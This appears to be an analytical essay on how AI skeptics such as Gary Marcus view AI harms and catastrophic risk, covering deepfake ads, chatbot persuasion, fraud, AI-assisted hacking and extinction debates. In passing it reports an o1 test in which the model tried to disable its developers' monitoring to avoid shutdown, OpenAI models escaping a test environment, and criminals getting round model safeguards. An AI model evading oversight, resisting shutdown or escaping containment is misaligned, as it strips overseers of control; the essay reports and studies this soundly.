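The total also covers very different uses. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake, which deceives nobody about anything important, while others used it to invent speeches. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an imitation of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave. More than 70% of the videos in the October sample carried no notice that AI had helped to make them. That omission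 matters much more for a fabricated speech than for a handshake.

Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). His win is weak evidence about the ads' effect, since he might have won by more without them, and Republicans, who lost heavily in the midterms, may have lost ground for reasons that outweighed any effect of advertising. To measure that effect, researchers would need to show the ads to some randomly chosen voters and keep them from others. Still, if convincing fakes could decide elections wherever one side used them freely, we would expect to have seen it in Texas in 2026.

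As in 2024, some of the worry has shifted from people believing fake content to people doubting real content. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared voters would start doubting what is real. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may still be influenced by claims in an ad they know is AI-made, and that others may stop believing anything. He described these as risks and gave no measurements.

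AI video is among the harms that come from AI working well. Political campaigns used almost none in 2024 and a great deal in 2026, at least partly because the quality improved, since viewers would laugh at a badly animated opponent. Although the technique has spread quickly, there is little evidence so far that it works.

### Conversation is a better persuader

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Researchers have since found that a conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's opinion a good deal further than an advertisement can.

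The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

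Developers could make a model up to 51% more persuasive by training it to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive by giving it better instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which supports what Simon and his colleagues had said about personalised propaganda. It is also a reason to doubt that campaigns will gain much from using data gathered during the midterms to aim future ads at very narrow audiences, a development Javaid (2026) described in *Postmortem of AI ads*.

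Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with about 16% across the study. The models persuaded people largely by including a lot of information in their replies, and the more they included, the more they got wrong. This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people, since the true claims in the same replies may have done so.

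Chatbots have a smaller effect on whom people vote for. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election. A chatbot that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is still several times the effect researchers usually find for political advertisements.

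Persuasion in conversation is harmful mainly because the model is competent enough to find a relevant argument in seconds and put it well. The same model also fails by making false claims. Marcus's description of systems that are fluent and unreliable fits this experiment better than the election deepfakes.

The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots, so the experiments don't show that propagandists could get people to do so. Few voters would spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to commercial chatbots every week, so a company that wanted to sway its users would have an audience. Marcus warned the Senate in 2023 that chatbots could shape opinions without users noticing. The persuasion studies make that warning more plausible, though they don't show that a company has swayed its users this way.

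### Fraud

Four of the 78 cases Kapoor and Narayanan studied were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. They excluded these from their argument because, they explained, a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, and scams hurt individuals rather than threaten democracy.

Fraud also needs to fool far fewer people than propaganda does. If a message fools one person in 10,000, a propagandist who reaches 100,000 voters changes ten minds, which will almost never matter. A swindler who reaches as many people makes $50,000 if each of his ten victims loses $5,000. The limits on demand and attention that protect elections therefore offer much less protection against fraud.

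In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared AI with human experts at writing the e-mails such frauds depend on. They sent test messages to 101 study participants. About 12% of those sent an ordinary junk message clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those sent a message that an AI had tailored to them without human help. Messages written by human experts also had a 54% click rate. The study was small, and people who click on a link don't necessarily go on to pay. But if an AI matches an expert, a criminal can use it to send messages of the same quality to far more people than an expert has time to write to.

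Criminals have also used deepfakes in much larger frauds. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message that seemed to come from the company's finance chief in Britain. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with what looked and sounded like several of his colleagues. They were all deepfakes, and he transferred about $25 million.

Bulk spam with a cloned logo can be produced carelessly, and criminals were sending it long before ChatGPT. The tailored e-mail and the false colleagues are harmful because the AI is competent. Europol was right in 2023 about the direction of change, and the evidence shows that AI makes some frauds easier. But it is hard to estimate how much AI has added to fraud overall, because victims usually can't tell who or what wrote a message, and the police seldom can either.

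### Breaking into computers

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers were using cheap open models, and others had bought access to commercial ones from illicit resellers. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

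Many organisations don't follow good security practice. They have often escaped attack because attackers had limited time and went after richer targets. If an attack takes almost no time or money, it becomes worthwhile to target a village school or a dentist.

The centre was describing what criminals already do, whereas the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured what the best models can do. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, about a simulated company network it had hardened against attack. The two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, with no human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

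The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that are supposed to make the models refuse such work, so an ordinary customer could not get the same result just by asking. But the institute had not deliberately left a way in, and both models had to do original security research to succeed, so the setup error alone doesn't explain the result.

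These harms come from the models' competence, and the timing supports this explanation. Marcus expected criminals to cause mayhem with the models of 2023. If unreliable output had been enough, the rise that the National Cyber Security Centre reported could have come in 2023 or 2024, when millions of people already had access to chatbots. It came in the autumn of 2026, after models had become good at doing long technical tasks on their own. Criminals may also have needed time to learn the tools, so the timing isn't conclusive.

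Misuse is still partly a result of the models' incompetence. In his December 2023 interview, Marcus said that these systems "aren’t smart enough to know when they’re being abused". If a safeguard fails to recognise a criminal pretending to be a security tester, the criminal can use all of the model's skill. Better safeguards would help with commercial models, including those that criminals reach through resellers. They would help much less with open models, because anyone who has downloaded one can remove its safeguards.

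## Where do the skeptics stand on catastrophic risk now?

Since 2023, Marcus has roughly held that AI will help criminals and cause deaths but is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. In July 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of doom from AI to about 3%, but in September 2026 he told people not to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. Mitchell and LeCun argued in 2023 that AI does not threaten humanity's existence, while Hofstadter had come to fear that it might.

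### Extinction and catastrophe

Two weeks after the Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts to sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Andrew Barto, who had compared AI developers with careless bridge builders when he explained his support for the pause letter.

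Marcus did not sign. In an AFP interview that the Taipei Times published in June 2023, he said the threat to humanity's existence could be "overblown" and that he wasn't very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried more about people building systems they couldn't control well. He also thought it fair to ask people who believed in the extinction risk why they were working on AI.

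In *p(doom)*, another essay from 2023, Marcus explained why he thought extinction unlikely. The title is Silicon Valley slang for the probability that AI will kill everyone, usually within about a century. Marcus couldn't construct a realistic story in which everybody dies, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. Covid had killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would reach every part of the world.

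He thought a catastrophe was much more likely, and defined it as an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, or about 80 million people. That is roughly as many as died in the Second World War. In one of his scenarios, criminals bet that American share prices will fall and then use AI to shut down the country's power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war.

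Unlike Marcus's warning of nuclear war in March 2023, this scenario has steps that people can examine. But several things have to go wrong in a row, and the last of them depend more on governments than on AI. If there were four steps, and each had a one in ten chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a one in 10,000 chance of happening. Marcus would answer that he can think of many such sequences, which is true, but we still wouldn't know their combined probability.

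Marcus accepted that extinction might be possible even though he couldn't imagine it. He pointed out that in 1990 hardly anyone foresaw social networks with a billion users. He also rejected the argument that people needn't worry about a risk nobody can estimate, since our ignorance doesn't make the danger any smaller. But that doesn't tell us how much to spend on preventing it. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student whom Marcus quoted, more usefully suggested that p(doom) matters only when it affects a decision. A government that would require safety tests whether the risk was 1% or 30% doesn't need a more precise estimate to do so, but it would need one before shutting down a whole industry.

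### From under 1% to about 3%

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of AI. They argued over whether p(doom) was about 50% or less than 1%, according to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Marcus took the low figure. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put it at "maybe 3%".

Marcus had changed his mind because of Elon Musk. On 9 July, launching a new version of his company xAI's chatbot, Grok, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he'd like to be alive to see it. Meanwhile, Grok was producing antisemitic abuse, and xAI could not stop it. Marcus inferred from the company's explanation that a few tiny changes had caused huge effects nobody predicted, and that xAI was controlling its AI mainly by trial and error. The US Defense Department had just begun using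 Grok, and Musk hoped to build tens of billions of robots.

Marcus had previously discounted extinction partly because he thought AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. In 2025 he saw a danger that didn't require malicious AI. A very powerful and reckless person could put badly controlled AI into robots, weapons and governments all over the world. The AI would have to be "massively empowered" but, he wrote, "not necessarily very smart". He had made the same point about power and intelligence when he signed the pause letter, but now he was thinking mostly about the character of the person giving AI that power.

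Marcus didn't calculate the 3%, and he himself gave several reasons to doubt the scenario. He thought Musk had almost no chance of making a billion robots that decade, Grok was a long way from AGI, and Musk's political influence was shrinking. His estimate had at least tripled after a few days of bad news, so it probably wasn't very stable. He may also have been mixing extinction with much broader harm, which he had carefully separated in 2023, because he ended by warning that someone might cause "significant harm to the world".

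Still, 3% is a lot. Few people would board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing, and a 3% chance of eight billion deaths equals 240 million deaths on average. Marcus responded by calling for legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties.

That October, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute instead asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Such a ban would do little about the danger Marcus had described in July, since Musk's robots could be dangerous without being superintelligent.

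At a conference in December 2025, Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, a comparison he first made in 2023. He added that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He meant that developers can't reliably get models to follow human intentions, so a model told not to harm people might still harm them. If he is right that AGI will need a different kind of technology, practising on language models may teach engineers little about how to control it, but governments and companies could still learn how to respond when an AI system misbehaves.

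### The extinction argument of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims. Some people thought his post was a blunder and others marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

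Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that famous people in AI had said similar things for years. Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, and Musk had put it as high as 20%. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive.

The gap between Marcus's and Hubinger's estimates is wider than it looks. Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. If Marcus's 3% covers the next century, it comes to about 0.03% a year, roughly a thirty-fifth of Hubinger's figure. That would explain how Marcus could raise his p(doom) "dramatically" and still regard warnings about 2030 as absurd.

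Marcus gave his reasons in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), addressed to a television journalist who had looked worried while listening to Coxon. He did not believe that machines were trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He said they were not superintelligent yet, though they presumably would be eventually. Even if they were hostile, superintelligent and impossible to unplug, he thought someone still had to explain how they would kill every human. He had never seen a sophisticated answer. The best attempt he knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

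Marcus is right to ask for details from anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to kill everyone within four years. Killing eight billion people scattered across the planet is a physical task, and it isn't obvious how far intelligence alone would get a machine. People who fear superintelligence often reply that a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But the rules of chess guarantee that the better player can win with the pieces on the board. Marcus's argument is weaker over a longer period, because he warned in 2023 against relying on what we can't imagine.

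He also blamed the people he calls doomers for making OpenAI and Anthropic rich. Every time they scream that AI will kill us all, he wrote, investors put in billions more. He didn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to back companies whose sales were growing fast. He had himself signed the pause letter, which he gave as one example of the doomers' talent for publicity.

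Marcus has therefore changed his mind more about the people who fear AI takeover than about takeover itself. In 2023 he joined them in a coalition and said that criticising other people's worries helped nobody. By 2026 he thought they had helped to create dangerously powerful companies. But he credited Coxon with revealing what people inside those companies believed, and found it terrifying that many of them had found ways to justify carrying on.

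A month later he told Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that letting the companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). In November he wrote about the industry's poor profits in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), and added that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused a massive outage at Microsoft. An AI system could cause deaths or an outage without trying to take over.

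### Mitchell, LeCun and the Munk Debate

Mitchell returned to her argument with Stuart Russell in December 2022, in an essay for *Quanta Magazine* about aligning AI with human values. She again argued that intelligence is not separate from goals and values. She doubted that machines could learn ethics just by observing people, because ideas such as kindness depend so much on the situation.

Six months later, Mitchell and LeCun argued before an audience in Toronto against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it.

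According to one critic of her performance, she argued that extinction was unlikely and that talking about it was "ungrounded speculation", because past fears had been overblown. If this summary is fair, her argument about intelligence and values is stronger, because it concerns the kind of machine people are afraid of. Past false alarms are a reason to be skeptical of new ones, but people can only look back on predictions of human extinction that were wrong, so the record would look the same even if the danger were real.

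*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (existential risk) reports that before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Although 92% said they might change their minds, few did. The final vote moved slightly towards Mitchell and LeCun, who opposed the motion. That made them the winners by the usual measure, but a large majority still supported the motion. One commenter noted that the voting system had failed at the end. Some people may not have followed up by e-mail, so such a small change might mean nothing.

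In a long 2023 post, LeCun also argued that the smartest person in a group isn't always in charge, and that people could build AI to be like a brilliant employee with no desire to dominate. He concluded that humans would always set the agenda. In his essay *p(doom)*, Marcus agreed that intelligence doesn't guarantee power but called the argument circular. He wrote that everybody wants to build obedient machines, and the question is whether anyone can. He found it hard to trust LeCun's promise because Meta, where LeCun worked, hadn't managed to stop its language models from hallucinating.

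Marcus was right about the logic, because LeCun described a goal for engineers and assumed they would reach it. LeCun still held his position in October 2024, when he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Unlike Mitchell, her mentor Hofstadter came to fear catastrophe. He had feared for years that machines would devalue human creativity, but he had thought that machines as intelligent as people were extremely far off. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that AI's rapid progress had overturned some of his deepest beliefs. He could now imagine AI destroying humanity, and he feared that even if it didn't, it would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

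Marcus and Hofstadter were both alarmed that year, Marcus because chatbots made mistakes and Hofstadter because they worked so well. Hofstadter's fear follows more directly from a belief in rapid progress, but it isn't evidence that a machine far beyond our understanding would want to harm us.

### How the views look in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*.

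After a result like this, it is hard to feel safe from AI because it is stupid. Marcus wrote in 2023 that "we are not" close to super-smart machines, but they arrived within three years, at least in mathematics. He could still say in September 2026 that superintelligence did not exist, since mathematics is only one field. That is less reassuring than it was when chatbots struggled with school arithmetic.

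His doubts about extinction depend less on AI being weak. Proving a theorem doesn't give a machine a reason to attack people or make people easier to kill. Mathematics also differs from most human activities because a program can check every line of a formal proof. Claude can try a thousand bad ideas, and the checker will reject them all. Nobody has a similar checker for military advice or commands sent to a power grid, so the proof is much better evidence of what AI can do than of whether people can trust it.

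Other progress has made the catastrophe Marcus described more plausible. In 2023 it was hard to believe that criminals could use a chatbot to shut down a national power grid. In 2026 two OpenAI models broke into a test network. That network had no defenders, and a real grid does, but the first step of his scenario is no longer hard to imagine. Anyone who shared his view in 2023 probably has more reason to worry now.

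The same progress is a problem for Mitchell's argument that general intelligence brings restraint. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July were very good at attacking computers, but they weren't restrained enough to stay inside it. Even if she would not count them as generally intelligent, they could still do damage. The escape is also a problem for LeCun, because OpenAI was trying to contain its models and failed.

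Davis, Booch and Etzioni made their clearest statements about AI takeover in 2014, 2016 and 2017, and they may have changed their minds since. Their actions after ChatGPT's release don't show whether they did, because people could sign the pause letter or fight deepfakes whatever they thought about extinction.

| Person | View before 2022 | Main concern since | Dated view on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
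| Marcus | Takeover is possible one day but not soon | Unreliable AI with too many users and too much power | July 2025: p(doom) of about 3%. September 2026: no extinction by 2030 and no takeover soon |
| Mitchell | General AI is decades or centuries away, and people trust weak AI too much | Talk of extinction is speculative | June 2023: AI is not an existential threat |
| Davis | Bostrom exaggerates, but general AI could be dangerous | Apparently supported the 2023 pause | 2014: restrict research before AI reaches human level |
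| Booch | Fear of superintelligence is a distraction | AI is unreliable for building software, according to Marcus | 2016: fear of takeover is "unfounded" |
| Etzioni | Superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | Deepfakes in elections | 2017: AI does not threaten humanity's existence |
| LeCun | Language models learn too little about the physical world | Language models are a dead end | October 2024: the threat is "complete B.S." |
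| Hofstadter | AI might turn people into "relics" | AI is becoming far more capable than people | 2023: AI could conceivably destroy humanity |

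## Can AI be both overrated and dangerous?

Marcus has long said that language models are overrated, and since late 2022 he has also said that they are dangerous. A journalist who interviewed him in May 2023 wondered why AI was now so formidable that society had to restrain it, if its builders had exaggerated what it could do. Marcus answered that the models were still pretty dumb but that people were suddenly giving them a lot of power.

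AI can be both, because "overrated" compares a product with its reputation, while "dangerous" describes the damage it can do. A second-hand car can be worth half its price and also have faulty brakes. But later critics raised a harder objection, that doubting AI leaves people unprepared for what is coming.

### Newton's charge

The technology journalist Casey Newton made this charge in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended a Berkeley conference on the future of AI and thought that AI's critics fell into two camps. People outside the industry tended to believe that AI "is fake and sucks", while people who built or studied it thought it was real and dangerous. Newton sided with the second camp.

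According to Newton, the outsiders argue that language models predict words without understanding them, and that making the models bigger brings smaller and smaller gains. In their view, the companies may never find a way around this, so they will probably never earn back what they spent. He thought people then concluded, though they rarely said so, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models will fade as NFTs, a fad for digital collectibles, did. Newton associated this view with Marcus and called the comfort it offers phony, because people who expect AI to fade away within months won't plan for what happens if it keeps improving.

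Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 as evidence that AI was real. He supported his claim that it was dangerous by quoting Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its model o1, which tried to disable its developers' monitoring 5% of the time when it believed that they were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal.

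The number of users shows that people find chatbots useful, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Amazon counted attempts, most of which presumably failed, and its figures don't show how much of the rise came from AI. The o1 result is better evidence because it concerns the model's own behavior, although Newton acknowledged that OpenAI had left the model free to be devious.

Newton also complained that skeptics focus on what AI does worst while engineers improve what it does best. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and by 2023 GPT-4 got them all right. Marcus told Newton by e-mail that developers had probably trained the newer models on his published examples, and that such models often fail on slight variations. The 2026 test, which used close variants of easy questions, partly supports him, since the best models did worse when they had to be right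 every time. But they still did well, which doesn't suggest that the technology is about to disappear.

### Alexander's version

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued with Marcus since 2022. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he read Marcus as arguing that a language model makes ridiculous mistakes no person would make, so it must lack a model of the world and will stay deficient until someone works out how to add one. Alexander replied that people don't have tidy models of the world either, but messy patterns of thought that resemble such a model when they work well. If he is right, a silly mistake doesn't show that a machine lacks some special part.

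In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that he had never claimed to have proof, only evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift (a basic change of method) at 90%, against Alexander's 60%. These estimates are closer than one might expect from their quarrel. Even Marcus left a 10% chance that existing methods would be enough, which is much higher than the risks people insure their houses against.

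Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He considered people who say that language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. He argued that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. He named Marcus and LeCun as skeptics about language models but did not say that either of them drew this conclusion.

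Alexander used Lindy's Law to estimate how long a new paradigm might take. This rule of thumb holds that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind language models, appeared nine years earlier, in 2017, which suggests that something equally important will arrive in about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which suggests that a change on that scale will take another sixteen years.

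Those are middle estimates, and the breakthrough could come sooner. If the last one came *a* years ago, the rule gives a probability of *x* / (*a* + *x*) that the next comes within *x* years. The chance of a successor to the transformer within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The chance of a successor to deep learning within five years is 5/21, or about 24%. Alexander concluded that even a skeptic should see a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm in the next three to five years.

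The calculation is very rough, because it rests on a single interval in each case and the answer depends on which breakthroughs we choose. AGI might also need more than one new idea. But Alexander needs only to show that "language models won't get there" is a poor reason to expect a delay of many decades, and he is right about that. Mitchell's 2019 estimate of "many decades, if not centuries" would need some other support.

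A new paradigm might also be worse. *Foom & Doom 1*, written by a self-described doomer, predicts that the AI that comes after language models will be different from them and more dangerous. Someone with this view can agree with Marcus about the limits of chatbots and still be much more frightened than he is.

### What Marcus answered

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus denied believing that AI was fake, the view Newton had associated with him. He said AGI would come, though not soon, and that language models would survive as one tool among many. Newton had conceded that Marcus didn't quite say AI was fake, but said his arguments were useful to people who did. Marcus compared this to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably enjoy her music.

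Other critics also found Newton's division too simple. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf wrote that AI was real but the hype around it was manufactured. Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, proposed at least nine groups of skeptics in place of Newton's two camps, according to Willison (2024).

Marcus also objected that few AI skeptics are known for comforting people. That fairly describes his own writing after ChatGPT, but in a 2019 interview he tried to reassure readers by observing that calculators show no interest in taking over society. Newton's charge fits that interview better than anything Marcus said in 2024.

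Marcus agreed with Newton on preparation. He wrote that he would bet a lot of money that language models were reaching their limits, but he "wouldn’t bet the entire species on it". He argued that if there was even a 5% chance he was wrong, governments should start preparing immediately, because a global treaty tends to take about a decade. This answers the charge of complacency, but it also undermines the skeptics' older advice to leave superintelligence for later. If defences take long enough to build, the work may need to start while the danger is still distant.

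In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus called Newton's concern about superintelligence legitimate but said that any defence must begin with a realistic idea of how much time is left. He is right that timing matters, but he has sometimes underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the same essay, he admitted that AI had beaten Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he had imagined. A government that relied on such a forecast would start preparing too late.

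Marcus's main reply was that Newton had wrongly assumed a stupid or overrated AI couldn't be dangerous. He gave the example of an army choosing targets with a system that tends to hallucinate, which he raised because OpenAI had just agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company. The system's stupidity would create the danger, since it may pick out a building with no soldiers in it. His other example was someone using a system with no grasp of facts to make propaganda, which it can do despite its stupidity.

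### How a better product can do more harm

Marcus told GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus* that much of the technology behind chatbots had existed for years, and that what changed society was that everybody was now using these unreliable tools. A simple formula shows why that matters. The expected harm from a system's errors in one day is roughly:

uses × error rate × share of errors that people act on unchecked × average cost of each such mistake

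Suppose a model answers 1 million questions a day and gets 10% of them wrong. Its users act on 5% of those 100,000 wrong answers without checking, and each mistake costs $20. The resulting 5,000 mistakes cause $100,000 of harm a day.

A few years later, a better model answers 1 billion questions a day and gets 2% wrong. Because it is usually right, people check it less and act on 10% of its errors. They therefore act on 2 million of its 20 million daily errors, which causes $40 million of harm. The harm is 400 times greater than before, even though the error rate is five times lower.

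These figures are invented, but they show that a skeptic can consistently say both that AI has improved and that it does more damage. They are also a reply to Platformer's point that chatbots in 2024 were more honest and helpful than two years earlier. The model in the example improves too, with the average harm per question falling from 10 cents to 4 cents, but total harm rises because people ask a thousand times as many questions. If the number of questions had stayed at 1 million, the better model would have cut the daily harm from $100,000 to $40,000.

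One objection to Marcus is that the same formula leaves out AI's benefits. Suppose each correct answer is worth 10 cents to the person who gets it. The old model then provides $90,000 of benefit a day and does $100,000 of harm, while the new one provides $98 million of benefit and does $40 million of harm. The harm has grown 400-fold, but the product has gone from a net loss of $10,000 a day to a net gain of $58 million. A rise in total harm is therefore a reason to look for cheap ways to reduce it, such as better warnings or slower releases, but it doesn't by itself show that people should stop using AI.

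The average cost can also be misleading. If a single mistake among the 2 million does $40 million of damage, perhaps because an agent shuts down a factory, it doubles that day's harm. The harm then depends as much on what people connect the model to as on how many of them use it.

This calculation does not depend on a machine being intelligent, ambitious or hard to switch off. Someone can accept every step of the low-risk inference and still believe that the harm from errors will grow. The charge of contradiction therefore fails for the ordinary harms that Marcus warned about, such as bad medical advice and false accusations.

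### Catastrophe with and without superintelligence

The possibility of catastrophe is harder to reconcile with the skeptics' earlier views, because they had argued that AI was too weak to fear. It helps to separate the probability of a catastrophe that requires superintelligence from the probability of one that doesn't.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone builds a superintelligence in the next ten years, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if so. Suppose also that if nobody builds one, there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe involving weaker AI. The total, again with invented figures, is:

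1% × 10% + 99% × 0.1% = 0.1% + 0.099% ≈ 0.2%

Half of the danger comes from weaker AI. The low-risk inference is an argument for keeping the 1% small. Even if it reduced the 1% to zero, a 0.1% danger would remain, which the skeptics' reassurances mostly ignored.

The calculation also shows why a skeptic might worry about different things than other people do. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 50% gets a total risk of about 5%, and weaker AI accounts for only about a hundredth of that. That person can reasonably treat Marcus's concerns as a side issue. For someone who puts the chance at 1%, weaker AI accounts for half of the total risk. Marcus's doubts about superintelligence therefore give him a good reason to concentrate on mediocre AI, and he can warn about it without giving up those doubts.

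But "weaker AI" ranges from the chatbots of 2023 to agents that can break into a company's network. If such agents raised the 0.1% to 1%, the total would rise to about 1.1%, and nine-tenths of it would have nothing to do with superintelligence. A skeptic who expected AI to stay clumsy would have had little reason to foresee that increase.

Harm from today's AI doesn't reduce the risk from superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021), Alexander accused the economist Daron Acemoglu of arguing that because AI is dangerous now, it can't be dangerous later. He compared this to saying that because climate change causes hurricanes today, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, one reader objected that today's warming leads to more warming, whereas narrow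 AI need not lead to superintelligence. That difference is real, and it makes harm from today's AI weak evidence for a later takeover, but it doesn't make that harm evidence against one.

Marcus has usually avoided Acemoglu's alleged mistake. When people complained in March 2023 that he was worrying about the wrong risks, Marcus replied that we should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore a smaller danger altogether.

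### Wars and epidemics

Marcus has warned that terrorists using language models might start a nuclear war or spread a terrible disease. Neither scenario requires superintelligence or a machine that takes control of anything. His warnings are therefore compatible with the low-risk inference if we read that inference narrowly, as a claim about machines taking control from people.

But the skeptics often used the inference more broadly. When Marcus and Davis compared people who feared superintelligence to fourteenth-century people worrying about traffic accidents, a reader could easily conclude that AI was too stupid to be involved in any catastrophe. That conclusion depends on the unstated premise that a catastrophe requires general intelligence. Marcus abandoned that premise in his warnings after ChatGPT, although his opinion of the machines had not changed.

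A system can be dangerous without being intelligent. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system with no real intelligence reported American missiles that did not exist. A duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system could have helped to start a war because its output went to people who might have acted on it.

Marcus's warnings about war and disease lack evidence for how much AI would add to the risk, and he gave no estimate. Nuclear war was possible before language models. If its chance over ten years was 5% without them and 5.1% with them, AI would be responsible for the extra 0.1 percentage points, which is worth preventing but much less than the headline suggests. His view of AI is consistent with the warnings but gives them little support.

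### Misuse that takes skill

Some kinds of misuse require the model to be good at a particular task, so warning about them does conflict with skepticism about what AI can do. In 2020 Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" that had trouble with causality, physical reasoning and mathematics. Marcus repeated the phrase in December 2024 and said that engineers had not robustly solved any of those problems.

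Marcus could consistently warn about both propaganda and fraud, because he had never denied that the models were fluent, and a fluent spouter of bullshit is well suited to propaganda and many kinds of fraud. It is much less suited to making a dangerous disease, which depends on the physical and causal knowledge that he said the models lacked. A chatbot that is likely to get doses wrong is unreliable for a poisoner as well as a patient. The more confident Marcus was that the models didn't understand the physical world, the less he should have feared that they would help someone make a disease worse than COVID-19.

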